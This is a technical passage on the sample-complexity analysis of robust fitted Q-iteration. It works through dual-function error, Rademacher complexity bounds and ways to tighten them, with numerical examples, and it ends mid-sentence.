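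*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), which studies robust prediction, also derives a dual problem over functions of the inputs. It makes a harder version of this problem manageable by restricting part of the solution to smooth functions. Work on decision problems still uses the theorem, most recently *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026).

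In 2022, Panaganti and colleagues added such a search to each round of fitted Q-iteration, where V changes every time. Yadlowsky and colleagues' θ(x) is itself the worst-case average, whereas a dual function only gives the η at which to evaluate the objective, so RFQI needs a further step to obtain a value.

### From a dual function to a value

That step uses the plug-in operator T_g, which is the robust Bellman operator with g(s, a) in place of the best η:

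(T_g f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ { (1 − ρ) g(s, a) − E[(g(s, a) − V(s'))₊] }.

For any function g, T_g f is at most Tf at every pair (s, a), because a suboptimal η can only understate the worst-case value. The two are equal at pairs where g(s, a) is a best η.

The error can still be large. With ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, RFQI allows dual variables up to 100. At η = 100, the expression in braces for pair B is 80 − 94 = −14, but the true worst-case value is 4.4 and no value can be negative. If pair B never occurred in the data, the dual loss would not penalise this choice.

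At pairs that do occur, the loss controls the error exactly. The shortfall Tf − T_g f at a pair is γ times the amount by which g(s, a) misses the minimum of the sign-reversed objective. Averaging over μ gives

average of |Tf − T_g f| = γ × ( L(g; f) − lowest possible dual loss ).

The proof has two steps. First, T_g f is never above Tf, so the absolute error is Tf − T_g f, and its average is γ times the difference between L(g; f) and the average of the separate minima. Second, by the interchange theorem, the average of the separate minima is the lowest possible dual loss, so the difference is the excess loss of g.

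We can check this with the constant function g = 10. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both pairs earn a reward of 1. For pair A, 10 is the best η, so there is no error. For pair B, the correct update is 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, but T_g gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is 0.36 too low. The average error is 0.18. The excess loss is −4.6 − (−4.8) = 0.2, and multiplying it by γ gives the same 0.18.

Without the pessimism property, errors above and below the true value could cancel, and we could infer little about individual pairs from a low excess loss. The property also makes the relationship between excess loss and error unusually favourable. In least-squares regression with no restriction on the functions, the excess loss is the mean squared error, so an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with being off by 0.1 everywhere. Here, the same excess loss means an average error of 0.009. Bounding the excess loss is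 therefore enough to bound the average error of the plug-in operator. We don't need to know how close g is to the best dual function, and where the objective is flat, g can be far from that function without increasing the loss.

The guarantee bounds only the average error over μ. A pair that makes up one record in a thousand can be off by 9 and add 0.009 to that average. Whether such an error matters depends on how often the learned policy visits the pair.

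Ghosh and colleagues use the same argument for data gathered during learning, and average over the pairs that a policy visits. They use dual functions that return two numbers for each pair, and they state the result as an upper bound on the error instead of an equality.

### What a limited class of functions costs

So far, g could be any integrable function, but that freedom is harmful with finite data. Suppose the dataset contains very many pairs, each appearing once and each with the same distribution of V(s') as pair A. ERM over all functions then sets g at each pair to the value of its one recorded next state, which leads to the overestimate of 5.76 seen earlier.

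This function does badly on new records from the same pairs. It takes the values 2, 6 and 10 at 20%, 30% and 50% of the pairs, and the dual objective at these values is 1.6, 4.0 and 5.2. The average is 4.12, so the true loss is −4.12, while the lowest possible loss is −5.2. T_g f is therefore about 0.97 too low on average. But RFQI computes its regression targets from the original records, where the estimate is too high. The pessimism of T_g concerns exact expectations, so it doesn't guarantee that the fitted values will be too low.

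RFQI therefore searches only a chosen class G of dual functions, such as neural networks of a given size. Such a class is usually not decomposable, so its lowest loss may be above the lowest loss over all functions. Panaganti and colleagues assume that this gap is at most ε_dual, the dual approximation error:

inf over g in G of L(g; f) − inf over g in L¹ of L(g; f) ≤ ε_dual, for every f in F.

In the two-pair example, if G contains only constants and F contains only the f that produced these values, then ε_dual = 0.2. Adding the function that is 10 at pair A and 8 at pair B to G reduces the error to zero. The condition has to hold for every f in F because V changes from round to round, and the best dual function changes with it. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar note that the error is zero if G contains a best dual function for every candidate f. Enlarging F may therefore require enlarging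 G.

A limited class also makes the result depend on how often each pair occurs. When all functions are available, the best g is the same for any μ that gives both pairs some probability, but when g must be constant, the more frequent pair has more influence. If 90% of the records come from pair A, the best constant is 10, pair B's worst-case value is 0.4 too low, and ε_dual is 0.04. If 90% come from pair B, the best constant is 8, pair A's worst-case value is 0.6 too low, and ε_dual is 0.06.

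In practice, ε_dual is hard to measure because one can't determine the lowest loss over all functions from data in which each pair appears at most once. One can fit a richer class and compare its loss with the original class's loss on fresh records. But the richer class may also miss the lowest loss, so the difference only estimates a lower bound on ε_dual.

For the function ĝ that ERM selects from G, the average error of T_ĝ f now splits into two parts:

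γ × ( L(ĝ; f) − lowest loss in G ) + γ × ( lowest loss in G − lowest loss over all functions ).

The first part is the sampling error, which depends on the number of records and on how easily functions in G can fit them by chance. The second part is at most γε_dual, and more data will not reduce it.

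## How does Rademacher complexity bound the error of the learned dual function?

To bound the sampling error, we need to bound the gap between the expected loss of ĝ, the dual function that ERM picks, and the lowest expected loss in G. Panaganti and colleagues do this with standard tools from statistical learning theory, adapted from the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). The main tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random noise. Until the final steps of the argument, the candidate value function f is fixed before anyone looks at the data, so V is fixed too.

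### Minimising the dual loss is quantile regression

On a dataset of N records, the empirical dual loss is

L̂(g; f) = (1/N) Σᵢ { (g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(sᵢ'))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ, aᵢ) }.

Ordinary regression predicts the mean of a response, while quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of it. Write u for the prediction, y for the response and τ for the level of the quantile. The loss for one record is

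τ(y − u)₊ + (1 − τ)(u − y)₊,

so each unit of underestimation costs τ and each unit of overestimation costs 1 − τ. Because (y − u)₊ equals (y − u) + (u − y)₊, we can rewrite this loss as

(u − y)₊ − τu + τy.

With τ = 1 − ρ, u = g(sᵢ, aᵢ) and y = V(sᵢ'), the first two terms are the dual loss of the record, and the third doesn't depend on g. Minimising the empirical dual loss is therefore quantile regression at level 1 − ρ, with V(s') as the response.

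With ρ = 0.2, the loss is 0.8 per unit of underestimation and 0.2 per unit of overestimation, so roughly 80% of the recorded values lie below the fitted function. If g is linear in its parameters, the fit is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. A neural network can be fitted by gradient descent, where each record moves g(sᵢ, aᵢ) up with strength 0.8 if g(sᵢ, aᵢ) is below V(sᵢ') and down with strength 0.2 if it is above.

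A small sample can give the wrong quantile. For pair A, ρ = 0.2 and V(s') is 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the dataset contains five records of the pair, the probability that at least four of the values are 6 or less is 6/32, or about 19%. In that case, 6 or a lower number minimises the empirical loss, although the best η is 10. At η = 6 the dual objective is 4.0 instead of 5.2, so the excess loss is 1.2. With 20 records, the probability of such a mistake falls to 0.6%. But in a large state space, a dataset rarely contains even two records of the same pair, so the analysis has to deal with whole functions.

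### Why one next state per record is enough

ERM makes sense only if the sample loss of a fixed function equals its true loss on average. The dual loss meets this condition, but some natural losses in reinforcement learning do not. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) considers directly minimising the Bellman error, the average squared difference between a candidate f and its own Bellman update, in the ordinary, non-robust problem. With only one recorded next state for each pair, the sample version is too high on average by the variance of V(s'). For pair A, that variance is 9.76 before discounting, so even a perfect candidate would appear to have a large error. Since the variance depends on f, minimising the sample loss favours candidates with little variation in V over correct ones.

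With a second, independent next state for every pair, one could estimate the variance and subtract it, but few real systems can return to an earlier state to provide one. Duan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general, even with a small function class. For any number of states S and any sample size n, there is a problem with S states, one action and a class of only two functions in which the expected excess Bellman error is at least of the order of √S/n, up to a constant ceiling.

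RFQI avoids the difficulty by holding V fixed in both fitting steps. In the dual step, g varies while each V(sᵢ') is a fixed number. In the regression step, the target is fixed before the search over F, so its variance adds the same amount to the loss of every function in F.

### What goes wrong without a limit on G

When every pair occurs once and resembles pair A, ERM over all functions fits each record separately and gives 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76 instead of 5.2. More records don't reduce this error if each one contains a new pair.

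If G contains only constants, ERM must choose one number for all the records. With enough records, it picks the 80% quantile of the recorded values, which is 10, and the estimate approaches 5.2. Function classes differ in whether choosing a value to suit one record also changes the values at the others. The number of functions in a class captures this only roughly, because many of them may take almost the same values on the data.

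### Measuring how well a class fits noise

A direct way to test a function class for overfitting is to split the dataset at random into two halves and search for the function whose average differs most between them. The halves come from the same distribution, so a large difference can only reflect chance. If records in the first half get the sign +1 and those in the second half get −1, the difference is proportional to the sum of the function's values, each multiplied by its record's sign.

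The empirical Rademacher complexity of G replaces the split with independent coin tosses σ₁, …, σ_N, each +1 or −1 with equal probability:

R(G) = average over the signs of { max over g in G of (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ g(sᵢ, aᵢ) }.

Rademacher complexity takes the maximum over functions before averaging over the random signs, so a different function can be best for each pattern of signs. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) and Bartlett and Mendelson (2001) brought it into learning theory.

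For two records, we can compute the Rademacher complexity by hand. The first row of the table has one dual function, which equals 10 at both records, and each later row adds another. The four middle columns give the highest value of σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ for each pattern of signs, where g₁ and g₂ are a dual function's values at the two records.

| Functions in G | + + | + − | − + | − − | R(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
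| (10, 10) | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| and (8, 8) | 20 | 0 | 0 | −16 | 0.5 |
| and (10, 8) | 20 | 2 | 0 | −16 | 0.75 |
| and (8, 10) | 20 | 2 | 2 | −16 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, the sum over the four patterns is 4, the average is 1, and dividing by N = 2 gives 0.5. A single function has zero complexity however large its values are, because the same function is used for every sign pattern. With all four functions, g can be 10 wherever the sign is positive and 8 wherever it is negative, so no class with values between 8 and 10 has higher complexity.

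The class containing only the constant functions 10 and 8 has a complexity of 0.5 on two records, 0.080 on 100 and 0.008 on 10,000. The complexity falls because random signs nearly cancel in a long sum and a constant can't match them individually, so ERM can learn from this class. ERM can't learn from the class of all functions with values between 8 and 10, which has a complexity of 1 on any number of records, provided every pair is different.

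### From the sample loss to the expected loss

Let g\* be the function in G with the lowest expected loss. Leaving f out of the notation, we can write the excess loss of ĝ as

L(ĝ) − L(g\*) = [L(ĝ) − L̂(ĝ)] + [L̂(ĝ) − L̂(g\*)] + [L̂(g\*) − L(g\*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because ĝ has the lowest sample loss in G. The last bracket involves a single function that doesn't depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded variables controls its sampling fluctuation. The first bracket is harder to bound because ERM picked ĝ for its low loss on these records, so the sample loss of ĝ tends to be too low. To cover any function ERM might pick, we bound this bracket by the uniform deviation, the largest value of L(g) − L̂(g) over all g in G.

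Symmetrisation bounds the average size of the uniform deviation. Imagine a second dataset of N records from the same distribution, with average loss L̂'(g). Nobody collects this dataset, and it only serves the proof. The expected loss L(g) is the average of L̂'(g) over all such datasets. Choosing the worst g after seeing the second dataset gives at least as large a gap as choosing it beforehand, so

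average of max { L(g) − L̂(g) } ≤ average of max { L̂'(g) − L̂(g) }.

The right-hand side contains, for each i, the loss on the i-th record of the second dataset minus the loss on the i-th record of the first. These two records have the same distribution, so swapping them reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the average unchanged. We can therefore choose a sign σᵢ = ±1 by coin toss for each i and multiply the difference by it without changing the average.

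If we choose one function to maximise the part from the first dataset and another to maximise the part from the second, the total can only increase. Each part is then the Rademacher complexity of the losses, written R(ℓ∘G), where ℓ is the loss on one record. The average uniform deviation is therefore at most twice the average of R(ℓ∘G).

This factor of two is sometimes exact. One example is the unrestricted class in which every pair resembles pair A, when g can take any value from 0 to 10 and the recorded pairs are a negligible fraction of all pairs. On a record with V(s') = v, the loss can be anything from −0.8v, at g = v, to 0, at g = 0. The best choice contributes 0.8v when the sign is negative and nothing when it is positive. Averaging over the signs gives R(ℓ∘G) = 0.4 × 7.2 = 2.88, so the bound is 5.76. The actual uniform deviation is also 5.76, because a function that matches every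 recorded value and is zero elsewhere has a sample loss of −5.76 and an expected loss of 0.

### From an average to a probability

Symmetrisation bounds an average over datasets, but we have only one dataset and want a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Markov's inequality would give this guarantee by dividing the average bound by δ, which makes the bound 20 times as large at δ = 0.05.

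McDiarmid's inequality is much cheaper. It applies to any quantity that depends on many independent records and changes little when one of them changes. If the loss always lies between −c and c, replacing one record changes every sample average by at most 2c/N, and so changes the uniform deviation by at most 2c/N. McDiarmid's inequality then keeps the uniform deviation within

c √(2 log(2/δ)/N)

of its average, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here "log" is the natural logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises this margin by only about 27%.

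The Rademacher complexity of the losses also changes by at most 2c/N when one record changes. A second use of the inequality therefore replaces its average over datasets with its value on the dataset at hand. Combining these two margins with the one for g\*, *Understanding Machine Learning* arrives at

L(ĝ) − L(g\*) ≤ 2R(ℓ∘G) + 5c √(2 log(8/δ)/N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Both the exchange of records and McDiarmid's inequality require the records to be independent. A log of one continuous run of the robot violates this, because each step begins where the last one ended.

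### Removing the loss

The bound contains the complexity of the losses, whereas the designer chooses the class G. The contraction lemma connects the two. On record i, the loss is a function of the single number t = g(sᵢ, aᵢ), namely

φᵢ(t) = (t − V(sᵢ'))₊ − (1 − ρ)t.

Suppose every φᵢ is M-Lipschitz, meaning that changing t changes φᵢ(t) by at most M times as much. The lemma then gives R(ℓ∘G) ≤ M R(G).

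The proof replaces one φᵢ at a time. With all the signs except σ₁ fixed, averaging over σ₁ gives half the sum of two maxima. One function g maximises φ₁(g₁) plus the remaining terms, and another function g' maximises −φ₁(g'₁) plus the remaining terms. By the Lipschitz condition, φ₁(g₁) − φ₁(g'₁) is at most M|g₁ − g'₁|. Exchanging g and g' doesn't change the sum of the remaining terms, so we can assume g₁ is the larger value and drop the absolute value. The resulting upper bound is the original expression with Mg₁ in place of φ₁(g₁). Repeating this for every record gives an upper bound of M times the complexity of G.

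For the dual loss, Panaganti and colleagues use M = 2 − ρ. The term (t − V(sᵢ'))₊ has a slope of at most 1, and the other term adds at most 1 − ρ. This bound is loose because the two slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

We can check the lemma on the constants 10 and 8, using two records whose next states are worth 10 and 2. If ρ = 0.2, the losses on the two records are (−8, 0) for the constant 10 and (−6.4, −0.4) for the constant 8. The Rademacher complexity of the losses is 0.4. The complexity of the constants is 0.5, so the lemma with M = 1.8 bounds the complexity of the losses by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

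The functions φᵢ can differ from record to record, because the lemma requires only that they share the constant M. This part of the bound therefore does not depend on the values V(sᵢ') or the candidate f.

### Counting the functions

For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity in terms of the number of functions, |G|. If every g in G has values between −B and B, then

R(G) ≤ B √(2 log|G|/N).

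The proof starts from the fact that a maximum is hard to average but an exponential sum is easy. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest signed sum is at most the total of the exponentials for all the functions in G. For one function, the signs are independent, so the average of its exponential is a product over records. Each factor is the average of exp(λgᵢ) and exp(−λgᵢ), which is at most exp(λ²gᵢ²/2). The whole product is then at most exp(λ²B²N/2). Adding up over G and taking logarithms, we find that the average of the largest signed sum is at most

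(log|G|)/λ + λB²N/2.

The first term decreases as λ grows, and the second increases. They are equal at λ = √(2 log|G|/(B²N)), where their sum is B√(2N log|G|). Dividing by N gives the lemma.

The bound depends on |G| only through its logarithm, because any one function is extremely unlikely to produce a large sum of random signs, and a class needs a great many functions before one of them is likely to do so by chance. If log|G| = 100, the class has about 2.7 × 10⁴³ functions, and doubling that number raises the bound by about a third of one per cent. Specifying one function in this class takes about 144 bits, which is enough for only four or five 32-bit parameters, so the class is very small by the standards of machine learning. The same line of argument applies to infinite classes, with other measures of size replacing |G|.

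### The constants for dual functions

Three constants now turn the general result into a bound for RFQI.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of g | 2/(ρ(1 − γ)) | 100 |
| Bound on the size of the loss, c | 5/(ρ(1 − γ)) | 250 |
| Lipschitz constant, M | 2 − ρ | 1.8 |

The bound on the loss comes from adding upper bounds on its two terms. The term (g − V)₊ is at most the largest g plus the largest V, or 2/(ρ(1 − γ)) + 1/(1 − γ), and the term (1 − ρ)g is at most 2/(ρ(1 − γ)). The sum is (4 + ρ)/(ρ(1 − γ)), which Panaganti and colleagues round up to 5/(ρ(1 − γ)) because ρ is at most 1.

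Twice the Lipschitz constant times Massart's bound is

2 × (2 − ρ) × 2/(ρ(1 − γ)) × √(2 log|G|/N),

and the margin for confidence is 5 × 5/(ρ(1 − γ)) × √(2 log(8/δ)/N). To get the error of the update, we multiply the sum by γ and add γε_dual for the part that more data cannot remove. For one candidate f, chosen in advance, this completes the argument.

### One dataset for every round

RFQI's first candidate is the zero function, which doesn't depend on the data. Every later candidate comes from a regression on the same records that the next dual step will use, so it isn't fixed in advance, and those records are no longer a fresh sample independent of it.

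The guarantee for a fixed f doesn't cover an f chosen to suit the data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are a trillion states and F contains a function for which V equals 10 at every recorded next state and 0 almost everywhere else. ERM can choose g = 10 everywhere, with a sample loss of −8, which suggests that the worst-case value of every pair is 8. On new records V(s') is almost always 0, so the correct worst-case value is close to 0. The expected loss at g = 10 is about 10 − 8 = 2, whereas g = 0 has a loss of about 0. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because if someone had fixed this f before collecting the data, the recorded next states would almost certainly not have been the few where V is 10.

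Panaganti and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold for all candidates in F at once. They use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the guarantee for each f fails with probability at most δ/|F|, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. This replaces log(8/δ) with log(8|F|/δ). The log|G| term doesn't change, because the contraction lemma and Massart's lemma hold with certainty for every f and every dataset.

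The result is Lemma 6 of the 2022 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

average of |Tf − T_ĝ f| ≤ (4γ(2 − ρ)/(ρ(1 − γ))) √(2 log|G|/N) + (25γ/(ρ(1 − γ))) √(2 log(8|F|/δ)/N) + γε_dual,

where the average is over μ, and ĝ is the dual function that ERM picks for that particular f. The number of rounds does not appear. Since the inequality covers every function in F, it covers every candidate that RFQI could produce, however long it runs. In the main text, Panaganti and colleagues summarise the sampling error as being of order log(|F|/δ)/√N. The lemma itself has the square root of that logarithm, and it also has a term for |G|.

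Using new data in every round also keeps the candidate independent of the records. Duan and colleagues analyse ordinary fitted Q-iteration for tasks that last H steps, with a separate set of n records for each step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so each regression takes its targets from a function fitted to other records. Their bound on the Bellman error contains log(H/δ) and the Rademacher complexity of the function class at each step, but no extra term for the number of functions that could have supplied the targets. They also study an algorithm that searches over the functions for all steps jointly. Its bound has an additional term for the complexity of the possible functions V, because the targets vary during the search.

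### The inequality with a million records

Take γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2, log|F| = log|G| = 100, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000,000, and suppose that ε_dual is zero. The first term is

324 × √(200/1,000,000) ≈ 4.6.

For the second term, log(8|F|/δ) is 100 + log 160, or about 105.1, which gives

1,125 × √(210.2/1,000,000) ≈ 16.3.

The bound on the average error is therefore about 20.9, although no value in this problem can exceed 10.

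The bound is also larger than the error of any dual function that RFQI could choose. The worst choice is g = 100 at a state-action pair where V(s') is always zero. The dual objective there is 80 − 100 = −20 instead of 0, so the update is 18 too low after discounting. Setting g = 0 everywhere, without using the data, would give an error of at most 7.2, because the update would be the reward alone and no worst-case value exceeds 0.8 × 10 = 8 before discounting.

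For one candidate fixed in advance, the second term would be 3.6 and the total 8.2, so the union bound over F accounts for 12.7 of the 20.9. Splitting the data between rounds would replace |F| in the union bound with the number of rounds, but each round would have less data. With 44 rounds, enough for exact updates to come within 0.1 of the optimal values, each round would have about 22,700 records and the total would rise to about 62. By this inequality, splitting gives a smaller total here only when log|F| exceeds roughly 1,300.

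The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many records.

| Records | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.9 |
| 10 million | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.7 |

The bound drops below the zero function's 7.2 at about 8.4 million records and reaches 1 at about 440 million. Much of the excess comes from the constants. The analysis allows for dual variables up to 100 and losses up to 250, but in this example the best η never exceeds 10 and the loss always lies between −8 and 20.

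## How tight is the bound, and what replaces it for neural networks and other infinite classes?

With a million records, the inequality gives a bound of 20.9. Most of that comes from the range of values allowed for g in the proof, and this range can be narrowed without harm.

### Tightening the constants

Panaganti and colleagues justify their upper limit for η, 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), by noting that the sign-reversed objective is zero at η = 0 and at least zero at the limit. Because the objective is convex, no larger η can be better. The limit can be far above the η that minimises the objective, since it is only a point where the objective is back to at least its starting level. The interval of Yang and colleagues, converted to the same radius, ends at (1 + ρ)/(ρ(1 − γ)), which also grows like 1/ρ. For γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, this endpoint is 60 instead of 100.

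The lowest point is at the (1 − ρ)-quantile of V(s'), which can't exceed the highest value of V. For problems whose states fit in a table, *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this fact to restrict the dual variable to the interval between the lowest and highest values of V. For RFQI, the corresponding interval is 0 to 1/(1 − γ), which is 0 to 10 when γ = 0.9.

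We can impose this limit by clipping g, which means replacing every value above 10 with 10. On each record, the loss rises by ρ for every unit by which g exceeds V(s'), so clipping never raises the loss, and therefore never raises the dual approximation error ε_dual.

The other two constants also shrink. The loss on one record, (t − V(s'))₊ − (1 − ρ)t, has slope −(1 − ρ) while t is below V(s') and slope ρ above it. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore m = max(ρ, 1 − ρ), which is 0.8 here, compared with 1.8 in the original proof. With t and V(s') both between 0 and 10, the loss lies between −8 and 2, so its size is at most m/(1 − γ) = 8, compared with 250. The same proof now gives

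average of |Tf − T_ĝ f| ≤ (2γm/(1 − γ)) √(2 log|G|/N) + (5γm/(1 − γ)) √(2 log(8|F|/δ)/N) + γε_dual.

For the inputs that gave 20.9, the total is about 0.73. The bound falls to 1 at roughly 530,000 records, compared with 440 million for the original.

The new inequality also drops the factor 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the original inequality gives a bound of about 430, and the new one gives 0.90. A small radius should not cause a large error, because the worst-case value approaches the ordinary expected value as ρ shrinks.

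Adding a constant to every loss changes neither the excess loss nor the Rademacher complexity, so we can shift the losses from [−8, 2] to [−5, 5]. Shifting the dual functions in the same way halves the bound on their size in Massart's lemma. Together, these shifts reduce the total further, to 0.43.

For finite classes, a more elementary argument does better still. Hoeffding's inequality controls the sampling error for one fixed pair of functions f and g, and a union bound extends it to all |F| × |G| pairs. The excess loss is at most twice the largest sampling error, so the average error is at most

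(2γ/(1 − γ)) √(log(2|F||G|/δ)/(2N)) + γε_dual,

or 0.18 in the example. Rademacher complexity is therefore an expensive detour when we can count the functions.

The fail state allows one more reduction. We can cap the candidates and the dual functions at 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), about 3.6 here, because if no value of f exceeds this level, no value of Tf does either (1 + 0.72 × 3.57 = 3.57).

| Calculation, with a million records | Bound on the average error |
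|---|---|
| Original inequality | 20.9 |
| g at most 10, with exact slope and size of the loss | 0.73 |
| Losses and dual functions also centred | 0.43 |
| Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all pairs | 0.18 |
| The same, with all values capped at 3.6 | 0.065 |

Since the cap falls as ρ rises, a larger radius now makes the bound smaller.

### A bound for infinitely many functions

A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so log|F| and log|G| are infinite and the bounds in the table give no guarantee. Panaganti and colleagues remark that covering numbers can replace the counts |F| and |G|. The covering number of a class at scale ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that contain all of its functions. We can apply the finite bound to one function from each ball, because every other function is close to one of these. For linear functions of 100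 features with a weight vector of length at most 10, the covering number is at most (1 + 20/ε)¹⁰⁰. At ε = 0.01 the logarithm of this bound is about 760, and a million records are easily enough for a class of that size.

Rademacher complexity gives a bound without choosing a scale. The earlier proof used it for G and relied on a union bound for F. To replace both counts, we consider the joint class J of losses on one record, in which f and g both vary:

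(g(s, a) − V(s'))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(s, a).

The best g in G now depends on f, and f depends on the data, so a bound for one fixed g\* no longer suffices. We need the largest sampling error in each direction. Symmetrisation bounds the average of each by 2R(J), and McDiarmid's inequality controls their sum. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

excess loss of ĝ ≤ 4R(J) + (1/(1 − γ)) √(2 log(1/δ)/N),

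where R(J) is an average over datasets. The last term is only 0.024 with a million records and δ = 0.05, so nearly everything depends on R(J).

To bound R(J), we split the loss into its two terms. The complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities, and the function (x)₊ has a slope of at most 1, so the contraction lemma removes it. If V_F is the class of all next-state value functions V that come from candidates in F, then

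R(J) ≤ R(G) + R(V_F) + (1 − ρ)R(G) = (2 − ρ)R(G) + R(V_F).

A different split gives a smaller coefficient. Because (x)₊ = (x + |x|)/2, the loss equals ½|g − V| − ½V − (½ − ρ)g. Applying the contraction lemma to the absolute value gives

R(J) ≤ max(ρ, 1 − ρ) R(G) + R(V_F),

which has the same coefficient for G as the tightened bound for a single candidate.

### What the maximum over actions costs

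The designer chooses F, but the bound contains the complexity of V_F, whose functions take a maximum over actions. Duan and colleagues prove that, with A actions,

R(V_F) ≤ √2 × A × R(F).

With ten actions, the factor is about 14. One way to derive it is to replace the single random sign for each record with a separate sign for each record and action, which introduces a factor of √2, and then to bound the A groups of signs one at a time.

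The complexity R(F) in this inequality is measured on recorded next states paired with uniformly random actions, because the maximum is over all actions. A class could be simple on the actions the robot took and still vary a great deal on those it avoided.

### Linear functions and kernels

Suppose that each pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) of length at most 1, and that G contains the functions w·φ(s, a) with a weight vector w of length at most W. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢφ(sᵢ, aᵢ), so

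R(G) = (W/N) × average length of Σᵢ σᵢφ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The signs are independent, so the products between different records average to zero and the mean squared length of the sum is at most N. The average length is then at most √N, which gives

R(G) ≤ W/√N.

The number of features doesn't appear. Duan and colleagues give a bound of W√(2d/N) for d features, which is always looser than this one.

For this class, the maximum over actions also increases the bound by a smaller factor. With one sign for each record and action, the sum has NA terms, so R(V_F) is at most √(2A) × W/√N. For example, with W = 10 for both classes, four actions, a million records and ρ = 0.2, R(G) is at most 0.01, R(V_F) is at most 0.028, and R(J) is at most 0.036. If all values are clipped to between 0 and 10, which cannot increase the complexity, the average error of the update is at most about 0.15, plus γε_dual. The general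 factor √2 × A would give 0.25 instead of 0.15. The bound holds for infinitely many candidates and dual functions at once.

The bound now depends on the length W instead of log|G|. Suppose each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. A function that equals 10 at all K pairs then needs a weight vector of length 10√K, and the complexity bound becomes 10√(K/N). With 10,000 pairs and a million records, the bound is 1. With as many pairs as records, it is 10, the whole range of values. This is the unrestricted case, in which ERM fits every record separately.

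A kernel k(x, x') measures the similarity of two pairs x and x'. It equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries. The argument above uses only inner products, so the bound W/√N still holds whenever k(x, x) is at most 1. If the kernel is very narrow, however, it is close to zero for any two different pairs in the data, and fitting all the records requires a weight vector with as large a norm as in the one-feature-per-pair case.

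Duan and colleagues also consider functions that use only s of d available features. If the features have a Gaussian distribution, the complexity is of the order of √(s log d/N), with a factor that depends on how correlated the features are. Choosing 10 features out of 10,000 gives s log d ≈ 92, so having many features available adds little to the complexity if the function uses few of them.

### Neural networks

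Duan and colleagues' examples do not include neural networks, but the same tools give a bound for small ones. A network with one hidden layer computes Σⱼ uⱼ(wⱼ·x)₊, where x is the input, wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j, and uⱼ is the weight out of it. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and that the sum of |uⱼ| times the length of wⱼ is at most B. The best response to random signs puts the whole budget B on a single unit, and the contraction lemma removes the (·)₊. The result is

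R(G) ≤ 2B/√N,

however many hidden units there are. If B = 10, a million records bring this down to 0.02.

If the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most M, each layer added to the network can multiply the bound by 2M. With M = 10, three more layers can multiply it by 8,000, from 0.02 to 160. Returning to 0.02 would then take 64 million times as many records.

Counting parameters avoids this product but requires a lot of data. A network stored in 32-bit numbers belongs to a finite class whose log-size is at most 22.2 per parameter. If f and g each use a network with 70,000 parameters, the combined log-size is about 3.1 million. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 22 with a million records and falls to 1 only at about 500 million.

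Refining the constants cannot make such bounds useful for a network large enough to match any pattern of signs on the dataset. If its values can range from 0 to 10, its Rademacher complexity is 5, and the term for G alone adds 4 × 0.8 × 5 = 16 to the bound on the excess loss. A network of this size may still predict well, since gradient descent reaches only some of the functions that the architecture can represent, but a bound that covers the whole class cannot take this into account.

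Fresh records are more informative here. If f and g are fixed before 100,000 new records are examined, the average dual loss of g on those records is within 0.043 of its true value with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the size of the network. We still can't calculate the excess loss, because we don't know the lowest attainable loss, but we can reliably tell which of two networks is better if their measured losses differ by more than the combined margin.

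### Is one over the square root of N the true rate?

All these bounds fall in proportion to 1/√N, or more slowly if the class has to grow. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the approach to several agents and keeps the square-root rate. It bounds the average dual error after k − 1 rounds by a term proportional to 1/√(k − 1), multiplied by a factor that depends on the radius.

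ERM cannot achieve a better rate in the worst case. Suppose there is one state-action pair, ρ = 0.2, and V(s') is 6 with probability 0.76 and 10 otherwise. The best η is 10. With 100 records, about one dataset in five contains 80 or more sixes, and ERM can then choose 6, which raises the expected loss by (0.8 − 0.76) × 4 = 0.16. With 10,000 records and a 0.796 probability of a six, the chance of this mistake is still about one in six, and it raises the expected loss by 0.016. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the mistake only slightly less likely and a tenth as large.

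This example is hard because the probability of a six is almost exactly 1 − ρ. For the example to stay hard as the dataset grows, that probability has to move closer to 1 − ρ. If it stays fixed at 0.76, ERM's chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the size of the dataset.

When V(s') varies continuously, the loss has a smooth minimum. The slope of the sign-reversed objective is zero at the quantile η\*, and moving away from η\* changes it at a rate equal to the probability density of V(s'). If that density is at most p, then

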